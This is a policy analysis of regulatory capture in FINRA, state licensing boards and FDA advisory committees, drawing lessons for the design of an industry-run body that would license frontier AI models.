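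Some brokers also had complaints removed from the database. Honigsberg and Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that these brokers were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA tightened the removal procedure in 2023. Neither study compares FINRA with another regulator of the same brokers, so they can't show whether self-regulation is to blame. They do suggest that FINRA let many people with worrying records stay in the industry.

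In 2015, FINRA's own economists found that the riskiest fifth of brokers, as predicted from their records, accounted for more than half of the harm to investors. FINRA's main rule on firms that employ many such brokers, which can require the firms to set money aside, took effect more than six years later, in 2022. This delay weakens the argument, made by supporters of an AI version of FINRA, that industry bodies can act quickly.

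Pressure to loosen the rules continues. FINRA was considering giving firms more freedom in how they approach customers when state regulators asked it, in September 2026, to watch brokers' use of social media and AI more closely, according to *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026). FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, has called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*.

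### Composition drift

FINRA's 12 public governors are its main structural protection against control by its members. These governors could gradually acquire ties to the industry while the official number of public seats stays the same, a risk known as composition drift.

Suppose a board starts with 12 public governors from universities, consumer groups and the courts, and 10 from the industry. Over eight years, four of the public governors leave, and retired brokerage executives replace them. The board still has 12 public and 10 industry governors, but 14 of the 22 have made their careers in the industry. If the 10 industry governors agree, they need only two public governors to vote with them for a majority.

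Public governors can have industry ties without anyone breaking a rule. In Thomas's description of FINRA's test, an industry governor has a current or recent association with a member firm, so an old tie may not count. Boards also like to recruit people who already understand the business. Eileen Murray, who became chair in 2020, was a public governor, although she had held senior jobs at Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse and had helped run the hedge fund Bridgewater. In 2017, an association of lawyers who represent investors complained that many public governors had ties to financial firms.

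A background in finance doesn't prove that a public governor is biased. A retired executive may know which of the industry's excuses to disbelieve, whereas a professor who knows nothing about trading may follow the industry governors. No known study has tracked the industry ties of FINRA's public governors over time or linked those ties to its decisions, so nobody knows how far the board has moved toward the industry. Researchers could at least track the ties, because FINRA publishes its governors' names and biographies.

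Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three on an AI body, and to serve for more than four years. But Thomas would also require a new governor to win the support of a majority of each group. With ten industry governors, any five could block a candidate. That would keep out people who know too little to command respect, as Thomas intends, but it would also keep out a well-qualified critic whom five industry governors disliked. After a few rounds of appointments, all the independent governors would be people the industry had found acceptable. It would be safer to let the industry comment on candidates without giving it a veto.

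### Can a private body use government power?

FINRA also faces a constitutional objection, which would apply to any AI body that could bind companies against their will. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand government power to private parties without adequate public control. In the doctrine's best-known case, in 1936, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set working hours for all of them, because it gave some companies power over others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

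FINRA's opponents usually also cite the Constitution's requirement that the president, a department head or a court appoint officials who exercise significant government power. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* sets out the resulting dilemma, in which FINRA is either a private body with too much government power or part of the government with improperly appointed leaders.

The standard reply is that industry members may hold such powers if a government supervisor must approve their decisions. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld a new coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Appeals courts later relied on the same reasoning to uphold the NASD's powers.

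#### The Alpine litigation

The most important recent challenge comes from Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to 2019, when FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine to leave the industry and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in October.

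In April 2023, with the internal appeal pending, FINRA started a faster proceeding to expel Alpine. It alleged that the firm had violated the panel's order more than 35,000 times by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions. In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled unanimously that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but the judges split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The majority did not decide the argument about appointments.

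FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to go further. InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case* reports that the Trump administration sided with FINRA. The court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

The case returned to a district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on April 23, 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts. Alpine would have to take the remaining count, which claimed a right to a jury trial, directly to an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Howell held that FINRA is a private organisation whose leaders don't need presidential appointment, and that it remains subordinate to the SEC, which can change its rules and reverse its penalties. Alpine's lawyers said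 they would appeal to the D.C. Circuit. No decision on that appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

Other cases could still change the law. In Smith's case, the Sixth Circuit said he might well have been entitled to a jury trial, but it didn't decide the point because he had not raised it with the SEC. As of October 2026, the Supreme Court had been asked to hear another challenge to FINRA's in-house fines but had not yet agreed to, according to *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement* (Corso, 2026).

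#### How much the SEC's review is worth

Howell's reasoning depends on the SEC's power to review and correct FINRA's actions. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers against FINRA, calls that review "symbolic at best" in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. He argues that the SEC relies on a record FINRA compiled, in a procedure that gives a broker fewer chances to present evidence than a court would.

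Review can also be very slow. Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina, spent ten years in proceedings over sanctions of just over $70,000, according to *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (New Civil Liberties Alliance, 2026). FINRA took four years to investigate and punish him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and a second round took another two. The alliance campaigns against the power of federal agencies, and it picked an extreme case. Its *NCLA to D.C. Circuit* (2026) describes a similar wait, in which the SEC took ten years to handle Lek Securities' appeal against a stock exchange's penalties. However, *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the judges at a hearing in October seemed to doubt that the delay had harmed the firm.

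Even a six-month delay could make an AI developer's appeal pointless, because a competitor might have released two better models by then. An AI law would need short deadlines for the supervisor and a rule on whether the developer could release the model during the appeal.

The larger gap is that only people whom FINRA has punished bring appeals. If FINRA decides not to punish a member, there is no penalty to appeal to the SEC, and the customers may never find out. The courts' remedy in Alpine's case protects firms from an overly harsh regulator, but it would have done nothing about the NASD, whose main failure was leniency towards its dealers. A supervisor has to inspect cases the private body closed or never opened to catch such leniency.

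### Three readings of the record for AI

Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the progressive Roosevelt Institute, wants public regulators to stay in charge and warns against rules that lock in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The odd-eighths case supports his view, since the NASD's own members profited from the practice and two government agencies had to compel them to change. Madoff's fraud shows that a public agency also needs competent staff who follow up complaints.

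In an August 2026 essay, the libertarian Cato Institute warns, based on the same history, that self-regulation turns into federal control. In the 1930s William O. Douglas, then chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and penalties in 1975. Cato accepts that some of this was justified, but thinks an AI body with many powers would also end up under federal control. It expects that courts would demand closer supervision of the body, which would bring the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

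Cato would therefore split the work. Private bodies, each specialising in an area such as cyberattacks or biological risks, would test models under the federal agency that knows that area. Either only the government could fine a developer or block a release, or a private body's decision to do so would take effect only after prompt review by an agency. This government check is the best part of the plan, because it keeps competitors from having the final word on one another's products. Dividing the testing by area is more doubtful, because a frontier model can help with both hacking and biology. Several bodies would have to test it, and each would need its own independent experts from a small field. Cato also wants evaluators to compete, but admits that developers might choose the most lenient one, as banks did with credit ratings.

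The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, rejects the FINRA model altogether. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's officials enforce federal law without a constitutional appointment, so a similar body for AI would be invalid too. Howell rejected that argument, but an appeals court could still accept it. A voluntary body such as the planned SAFA would avoid the problem as long as it had no legal power over anyone.

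If Morgan won, Congress would still have another option. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up a non-profit board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The SEC appoints its five members, and only two may be or have been certified public accountants. An AI board with the same structure would answer most of the objection about appointments and would limit the industry's seats by law.

Having officials appoint the board would reduce the developers' influence but increase the president's. Thomas values the FINRA model largely because the president couldn't dismiss the governors, whereas presidents can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Morgan considers that independence unconstitutional.

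An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA. Hoefer, who supports the FINRA model, thinks this makes capture a greater danger, and would have the law expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. FINRA loses little of its income when a member firm leaves, but a body with six developers could lose a sixth of its income if one left. Thomas would instead collect the money from companies that supply computing power, so that no developer could use its contribution as leverage. This would work better for a developer that rents all its chips than for Google, which both sells computing power and trains frontier models, and so would still be one of the largest contributors.

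## State licensing boards run by the licensed profession

Members of the profession usually hold most of the seats on the state boards that license dentists, nurses, barbers and other workers in the United States. Most of these boards have little or no supervision, whereas FINRA has a federal supervisor that can overturn its decisions. A board of AI developers that approved rivals' models would be similar, because its members would also decide who may compete with them. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in a case about a licensing board that had shut out competitors.

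### How North Carolina's dentists stopped cheap teeth whitening

North Carolina's State Board of Dental Examiners had eight members. Six had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists, and the state's hygienists elected a hygienist as the seventh. The governor appointed only the eighth member, a consumer, and the law gave public officials no way to remove the elected members.

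Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less, and dentists complained to the board. According to the court's opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, few complaints warned of harm to consumers and most were about low prices. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer on the board took part. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during this period had earned substantial fees from whitening.

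From 2006, the board sent at least 47 official letters telling non-dentists who whitened teeth, and makers of whitening products, to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although the state's law on dentistry did not mention whitening. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering the service in North Carolina. The board could instead have sued the non-dentists or proposed a rule for a separate state commission to review, and either step would have brought in someone from outside the profession.

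In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the board with illegally excluding competitors. The FTC rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board replied that competition law didn't apply to it because it was a state agency.

### When a state board has to obey competition law

The exemption the board claimed dates from *Parker v. Brown*, a 1943 case about California raisin growers. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant federal competition law to stop states from restricting competition as a matter of policy. A state legislature may therefore reserve teeth whitening for dentists, even if that is a bad idea. When the legislature leaves the decision to people who compete in the market, the exemption applies only if the state has clearly expressed a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises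 how the competitors carry it out.

In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the supervision condition applies to any state board on which "a controlling number" of decision-makers are active in the occupation it regulates. The dental board lost because it hadn't claimed that the state supervised its campaign.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, worried that ethical standards and commercial motives can blend in ways that practitioners themselves find hard to notice. He did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. A dentist may sincerely believe that only dentists should whiten teeth, just as an engineer at a large AI developer may sincerely believe that only companies with large safety teams should train frontier models.

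Justice Alito objected that states had been putting practitioners on medical and dental boards since before Congress passed the competition law in 1890. The raisin programme in *Parker* had also required growers' approval. He asked what "a controlling number" meant, and whether someone who stopped practising during a short term on the board would still count towards it. His history is persuasive, but his rule would let a state exempt any group of competitors from competition law by calling them an agency.

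In guidance that does not bind the commission, FTC staff (2015) answered some of Alito's questions. They count a board member as an active market participant if the member holds a licence from the board or provides a service it regulates, even if the member has suspended their practice to serve and intends to return. It makes no difference whether the governor or the profession chose them.

The staff also explain how a minority can control a board. In one example, a board has three electricians and four other members, and a new rule needs five votes. The electricians have a veto, so the state must supervise the board. Supervision may also be required if a simple majority can pass a rule but the other four members know little about the board's business and routinely defer to the electricians.

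#### What counts as active supervision

The Supreme Court has set only a few fixed requirements. The supervisor must:

- review the substance of the board's decision as well as the procedure;
- have the power to veto or change it;
- actually make a decision, since the mere possibility of review is not enough;
- not be active in the market itself.

FTC staff add that the review must come before the restriction takes effect. In their example, a dental board proposes a rule that only dentists may whiten teeth. A state agency invites comments from dentists, their competitors and the public, studies the safety evidence and prices, and holds a hearing. It then approves, changes or rejects the rule in writing, with reasons. The staff would not accept an attorney general who only advises the board, an official with one vote among several, or an agency that could veto decisions but approves them after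 only a cursory review.

A board without active supervision has to defend its actions like any other defendant, but it hasn't necessarily broken the law, because competition law permits reasonable restrictions. The staff think a board that suspends one electrician out of several hundred for poor work probably does no unreasonable harm to competition. That reasoning would not apply to a market with six frontier developers, where suspending one removes a sixth of the suppliers.

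### How many boards practitioners control

The dental board's membership was typical. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) examined the laws governing all 1,790 state licensing boards and found that 1,515 of them, or 85 percent, must have a majority of members licensed by the board.

Practitioners have even more control in practice. Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that seats for outsiders were often empty. One seat on Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters had been vacant for five years. New Jersey's court-reporting board should have had six members, but at several meetings only two were present, both of them court reporters. Some laws also stop outsiders from voting on the questions that matter most to competitors. The lay member of South Carolina's dental board can't vote on licensing examinations.

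Professional associations often influence who sits on state licensing boards. Slivinski (2022) reports in *Choosing the Gatekeepers* that dozens of states require the governor to choose industry members from a list provided by the association. The study was published by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing rules. A similar requirement in an AI law would let a trade association of developers decide which developers' employees could serve.

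The Supreme Court's ruling led to more than a dozen lawsuits against boards by 2017. In one, the telemedicine company Teladoc challenged a Texas medical board rule requiring doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely. Teladoc, like the whitening kiosks, offered a cheaper service that the established profession had not planned for.

### Strict with outsiders, lenient with members

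A board that serves its own profession can be expected to be strict with outsiders and lenient with members, as the NASD was in the 1990s. Researchers can test for this by comparing how often a board acts on complaints against each group and how heavy the penalties are, ideally in cases where the public faced similar harm.

Allensworth spent hundreds of hours at board meetings for a later book. Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025), a review of the book, describes Tennessee's board for alarm-system contractors. Customers complained of poor installation, high-pressure sales and exploitation of the elderly, but the board was ten times as likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work as on one about quality or safety.

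Ease of proof may explain some of that gap, because an official can check in minutes whether a contractor has a licence, whereas proving bad workmanship may take an expert. But Allensworth also found that boards gave their stiffest penalties in cases that competitors had started, which ease of proof explains less well.

The evidence on leniency comes mostly from medicine. *Two nations separated by a common goal* (Gallagher and Allensworth, 2025) compared 25,726 disciplinary cases against doctors from 2014 to 2023 and found that 28 percent of the US cases ended in a severe sanction, against 83 percent in the United Kingdom. British doctors face a tribunal that includes people from outside medicine and is separate from the body that sets professional standards. *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2025) found only one US medical board, Rhode Island's, whose governing law did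 not give medical professionals a majority.

The difference between 28 and 83 percent probably exaggerates American leniency. The UK's regulator can settle less serious cases with a warning before they reach the tribunal, so the tribunal sees worse cases on average. In a smaller study, Allensworth and Gallagher compared Tennessee with the UK by type of misconduct. In sexual misconduct cases, 67 percent in Tennessee ended with the doctor unable to practise, at least temporarily, compared with 95 percent in the UK. This comparison is fairer but rests on only 50 cases. Tennessee also took serious action against a larger share of all its doctors than the UK did. The researchers suspect that misconduct is more common in Tennessee, but did not measure it directly.

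A board's money and staff also affect how strict it is. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, Law and Hansen compared US medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that boards disciplined doctors more often if they were larger, had more staff or were organisationally independent of the state government. Some of the leniency may therefore come from a lack of investigators, and moving a board into a government department would not necessarily make it stricter.

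### What licensing does to wages, prices and quality

Because states license different occupations, economists can compare the same job with and without a licence. Opticians need one in Texas, for example, but not in Louisiana. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimate in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 percent and reduces employment by 29 percent.

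Kleiner and Soltas put the net loss at 12 percent of the value that the occupation creates for workers and consumers. Workers bear about 70 percent of this loss, because higher wages cover only about 60 percent of what the required training costs them. Established practitioners may avoid that cost, since new requirements often exempt people already in the job. Such exemptions make raising the requirements attractive to a board of practitioners. Tennessee's board for alcohol and drug counsellors raised its initial requirement of 1,500 hours of supervised practice to 6,000 over 30 years, according to a Cato Institute review of Allensworth's book. The new requirement amounts to about three years of full-time work. A developer with a model already on the market could similarly gain if later applicants faced a harder test.

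Defenders of licensing reply that it protects quality. Customers often can't tell a careful professional from a careless one, so careful practitioners may struggle to charge enough to cover the cost of their training. Kleiner and Soltas found some support for this. Customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset about 80 percent of the increase in price. The benefit was larger in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating from this pattern, they estimate that licensing does more good than harm in occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law.

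Studies that measure quality directly are less favourable to licensing. The economists Allensworth cites found that licensing raised prices by about 10 percent and had an ambiguous effect on quality. The Institute for Justice's *Prior Research Findings* discusses four studies of services such as floristry and hairdressing, and three of them suggest that licensing has no effect on quality. The institute, which sues states over licensing rules, carried out one of those three, a blind comparison of flower arrangements.

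None of this research isolates the effect of having practitioners on the board, because nearly every board has a majority of them. Kleiner and Soltas also measure quality by what customers will pay, which leaves out harm to anyone else. Harm to other people is the main reason for requiring a licence for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The wage and employment figures are therefore a useful warning about barriers to entry, but Congress can't decide from them whether to license frontier models.

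### Applying the rule to a board of AI developers

Suppose a seven-member board must approve every frontier model before release, approval takes five votes, and three members work for different developers. The other four members can't approve a model by themselves, so those three have the same kind of veto as the electricians. If they use it to reject a cheaper model from a fourth company, whether competition law applies depends on who created the board.

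If the developers set up the board themselves, as with SAFA, they can't use the exemption for state policy. The fourth company could sue, and a court would then consider the cartel accusation already made against SAFA's founders. The developers might win if the company's model had failed a reasonable safety test that their own models also had to pass.

A board created by a state such as California would have to meet both of the Supreme Court's conditions to be exempt from antitrust law. The legislature would have to make clear that the board may keep models off the market, and a state official would have to review any refusal on its merits. A rule that made refusals final unless the official objected within ten days would not be enough if the official never looked at them. The official would also need specialists who understood the tests, and a state that had turned to developers because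 it lacked such people would struggle to find them. The FTC's staff say a state can avoid the problem by making a board purely advisory or by appointing only people with no financial interest in the occupation.

The Supreme Court's test concerns state policy, so it would not govern a board created by Congress. Congress could explicitly exempt such a board from competition law. If it didn't, close federal supervision might still give the board a defence. Either way, Congress could apply the same test by requiring a federal agency to review each refusal promptly and on its merits.

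Competition law, like appeals against FINRA's penalties, would do little about leniency, because developers that approved one another's models after weak tests would have excluded nobody. The FTC staff's definition of an active market participant also leaves out some people with a large financial interest in the board's decisions. It would not cover an executive at a chip company that trained no models, or a professor who owned shares in a developer, because neither would need the board's approval for anything. Only a separate rule on financial interests would keep them from voting.

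## Financial ties and votes on US drug advisory committees

Advisory committees at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide better evidence than the state licensing boards on how members' private interests affect their votes. Before the FDA decides whether a company may sell a new drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote in public. Some of these experts have financial ties to the affected companies and others don't, so researchers can compare how the two groups vote on the same drug.

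### What the committees do

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, according to the Government Accountability Office's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). The two that review opioid painkillers each have 11 regular voting members, including one who represents consumers. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA can add temporary members who know the subject of a particular meeting. According to Urfalino and Costa, between 6 and 18 people usually vote, but the number can reach 30. At meetings, FDA staff and the company present evidence, members of the public can speak, and the committee then discusses questions such as whether the FDA should approve the drug.

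A committee may also include a drug industry representative, who can't vote and is exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit official membership for employees of the companies it regulates. This changed less than it seemed to, because company representatives already had no vote, as PharmaVoice points out, and federal law requires an industry representative on some committees.

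The committees advise the FDA, which makes the final decision. Joseph Daval, who studied votes from 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA's decisions matched the committees' votes 86 percent of the time, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. After a negative vote, the agency declined to approve only 67 percent of the drugs. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when the two disagreed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. The agency also seeks advice less often, having consulted committees on about half of new drugs in 2010 but only 6 percent in 2021.

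Because the committees only advise the FDA, a biased vote can influence the agency but can't put a drug on the market. An AI licensing board's vote would itself decide whether a model is licensed.

### Disclosure, recusal and waivers in 2026

Before each meeting, members list their relevant investments, jobs, consulting work, contracts and grants, along with the financial interests of their spouses and dependent children. They also report paid speaking, writing and expert testimony from the previous 12 months. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members disclose and don't check other sources.

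If a member has a financial interest that the meeting could affect, the FDA must exclude the member or grant a waiver. It can grant one on either of two grounds:

- the interest is too small to be likely to affect the member's work;
- the need for the member's expertise outweighs the potential conflict.

When the FDA grants a waiver to a committee member with a financial interest, it must publish the type and size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. Under a separate procedure, it can authorise a member to take part despite a relationship that only makes them look partial, such as a close friendship with someone at the company. The FDA says that ethics regulations generally forbid it to publish the details of these relationships.

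GAO's figures show how often the FDA used these powers from June 2018 to May 2025 for the opioid committees, and from June 2018 to September 2024 for the others.

| Drug committees | Invitations to members | Recusals | Financial waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | 496 | 15 (3.0 percent) | 1 (0.2 percent) |
| Cancer | 673 | 57 (8.5 percent) | 24 (3.6 percent) |
| All others | 1,893 | 66 (3.5 percent) | 27 (1.4 percent) |

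The only waiver on the opioid committees went to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing companies. The FDA judged that the member's expertise was necessary and that the shares, worth less than 5 percent of the member's investments outside real estate, were unlikely to matter.

Outsiders can read that explanation but can't check it against a published standard. The FDA used to publish a ten-step procedure for judging financial interests, but withdrew it in 2019 to update it. As of March 2026 it had not issued a replacement, more than 13 years after Congress required guidance on the subject. The health department generally agreed with GAO that the FDA should set a date for issuing one.

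### Lurie and colleagues' test of removing members with ties

The first detailed study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 for disclosing too little. For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 meetings that 16 drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voter disclosed a financial tie at 73 percent of the meetings. Members and voting consultants had a tie in 28 percent of their appearances, yet the FDA recused members only 22 times.

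Half of the meetings concerned a specific product, and 76 of these included a usable yes-or-no vote. The researchers chose one question from each meeting, preferring questions about approval and picking at random if several were equally suitable. They distinguished ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, from ties to its competitors.

To compare voters who had heard the same evidence, they calculated the effect within each meeting and combined the results. They left out 34 unanimous meetings, which can't show a difference between voters, and meetings where nobody had a relevant tie.

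| Voter's tie | Meetings | Likelihood of voting for the drug, relative to voters without that tie | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

A value of 1.20 means that if 50 percent of the voters without ties supported a drug, about 60 percent of those tied to a competitor did. The sponsor figure comes from so few meetings that the true effect could be large in either direction.

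The result for competitors is odd, since one might expect a consultant for a rival company to oppose the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst ties to sponsors, or that people with ties to any drug company may tend to favour the industry. The second explanation would not apply well to an AI board, because an employee of a developer has much more to gain from a rival's delay than a professor who occasionally advises a drug company.

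In the study's best-known analysis, removing the members with financial ties would not have reversed the result of any of the 43 meetings that had a usable vote and at least one such member. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug in 31 meetings and more favourable in eight, and left it unchanged in four.

The change in margins is weak evidence of bias. If a committee votes 10–0 for a drug and three members have ties, removing them leaves 7–0, so the margin falls by three votes even though everyone agreed. The unchanged results are also weaker evidence against bias than they seem. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that excluding members with ties would not have changed any result in 221 meetings, but most of those meetings had no vote that the researchers could test. Excluding votes also can't show whether a member with ties persuaded colleagues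 during the discussion.

Lurie and colleagues mistakenly wrote that each person with a tie made the meeting 10 percent more likely to favour the drug, and RAPS's *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees* repeated this. The 10 percent figure applies to individual members' votes. Across whole meetings, the researchers found no relationship between the share of members with ties and the outcome.

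### Pham-Kanter's distinction between one company and several

The FDA commissioned a larger study from the contractor ERG, which extended the analysis to 2008. That study also found no statistically significant relationship between ties and votes, according to Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). The economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter then collected enough data to distinguish members tied to one company from members tied to several.

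*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 individual votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. Its results are odds ratios, which compare the odds that a member with financial ties voted for the sponsor with the odds for a member without ties. The table converts these ratios into the chance of a vote for the sponsor on a question where members without ties split evenly. The confidence intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published p-values.

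| Member's ties | Odds ratio | 95 percent confidence interval | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 50 percent |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 1.0 to 2.1 | 60 percent |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.8 to 1.8 | 54 percent |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 1.6 to 15 | 83 percent |

Members who sat on the sponsor's own advisory board were by far the most favourable to it, though the interval is wide, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Members who owned part of the sponsor, sat on its steering committee or were paid to speak for it were also more likely to vote in its favour, if they had no such tie to a competitor.

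Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not vote in a detectably different way from members with no ties. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that they may depend less on any one company, or may be a different kind of person, more expert or more sceptical. But the confidence interval for this group includes 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor, so the data don't rule out the same bias in both groups.

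Basing a rule on this finding would be risky. Pham-Kanter warned that a doctor with a financial tie to one company might add ties to others to look unbiased. An AI board that counted ties to several developers as a sign of independence would give its members the same incentive.

### Do the ties change votes?

Later research has not settled how large the effect is. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relationship between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their finances did.

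Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior*, studied members whose relationships gave only an appearance of bias. These members mostly voted with the majority, and the researchers found no association between their relationships and their votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members mixed.

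None of these researchers could assign ties at random, so they can't show that money changed anyone's vote. A company is likely to invite doctors who already think well of its drug to join its advisory board, and those doctors might have voted for the drug without being paid. The FDA also screens out some members with the largest ties, which could make the remaining ties look less harmful than ties in general. A better study would compare the same person's votes on similar drugs with and without a tie, so that general enthusiasm for new medicines would not distort the result.

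Someone choosing a committee's members doesn't need to know whether a company's fees influence how advisers vote. If the company picked an adviser because they already liked its product, a committee that includes them still leans towards the company. An AI board could therefore bar members of a developer's advisory board from voting on that developer's models without first proving that the fee influences them.

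### How a small average effect can decide a close vote

In February 2005 an FDA panel considered three painkillers of the same type, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx, after evidence that such drugs could harm the heart. Ten of its members had ties to the drugs' makers. Columbia Journalism Review, summarising an analysis by New York Times reporters, describes how they voted:

| Question | Ten members with ties | Other members | Whole panel |
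|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Bextra on the market? | 9–1 for | 12–8 against | 17–13 for |
| Let Vioxx return? | 9–1 for | 14–8 against | 17–15 for |

The ten members' votes decided both questions. They did not change the outcome for Celebrex, because only one panel member voted to withdraw it. Lurie and colleagues' sample did not include this meeting. It took place after their study period, and the FDA did not classify it as being about a specific product.

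A simple calculation shows why an average can hide such cases. Suppose a committee has 11 members who vote independently. Three have financial ties, and the evidence is so balanced that each of the other eight is equally likely to vote yes or no. If the three were just as undecided, the drug would have a 50 percent chance of winning a majority. If their ties raised each one's chance of voting yes to 60 percent, the drug's chance would rise to 57 percent. If their ties raised it to 85 percent, roughly the effect of an advisory-board tie, the drug's chance would rise to 75 percent.

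If the evidence is strong and each of the eight is 90 percent likely to vote yes, the drug gets a majority more than 99 percent of the time, whether the three members' chances of voting yes are 50 or 85 percent. If nine meetings in ten are like this, and ties raise the chance of approval by 25 percentage points in the tenth, the average chance of approval rises by only about three points, which a study of all the meetings could easily miss.

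Later evidence fits this pattern. The FDA's cancer committee voted on six uses of three immunotherapies. Members with waivers voted to keep the uses on the market more than three-quarters of the time, and other members did so about two-thirds of the time. One of the six results would have been different without the members who had waivers, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*.

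Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, wanted committees to discuss general problems in drug development instead of holding what he called a "gladiator vote" on each product. That would remove the chance that one member with a financial conflict of interest decides a result, but members seem to value voting. In a survey of current and former members, 95 percent agreed that committees should vote on a product's benefits and risks (HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*). A board that licenses AI models can't avoid the problem this way, because it has to approve or reject each model.

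### Payments after the vote

The FDA asks committee members about current and recent ties and about prospective employers, but not about payments they might hope to receive later. The journalist Charles Piller, in Science (2018), followed 107 physicians who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Over nearly four years, 40 of them each received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or their competitors. Seven received more than $1 million.

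In 2010, for example, a committee voted 7–1 for AstraZeneca's blood thinner Brilinta. AstraZeneca and makers of similar drugs later paid Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist on the committee, more than $200,000 for travel, fees and consulting. Halperin told Science that no expectation of payment had influenced the vote, but agreed that such expectations can bias people in general.

These totals don't show that companies were rewarding votes. Leading specialists attract consulting work and research money anyway, and some of the money came from competitors that may not have welcomed the approval. Comparing payments to members who voted for a drug with payments to those who voted against it would be more informative.

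Piller also found older ties that the FDA had neither disclosed nor issued waivers for. Of the 17 physicians who earned most after the votes, 11 had acknowledged in journal articles that competitors were supporting them at the time of a meeting or in the year before. Five of the 11 also had support from the drug's maker. Because of such gaps, a study that relies on official disclosures would count some members with ties as having none, making members with and without ties look more alike than they are.

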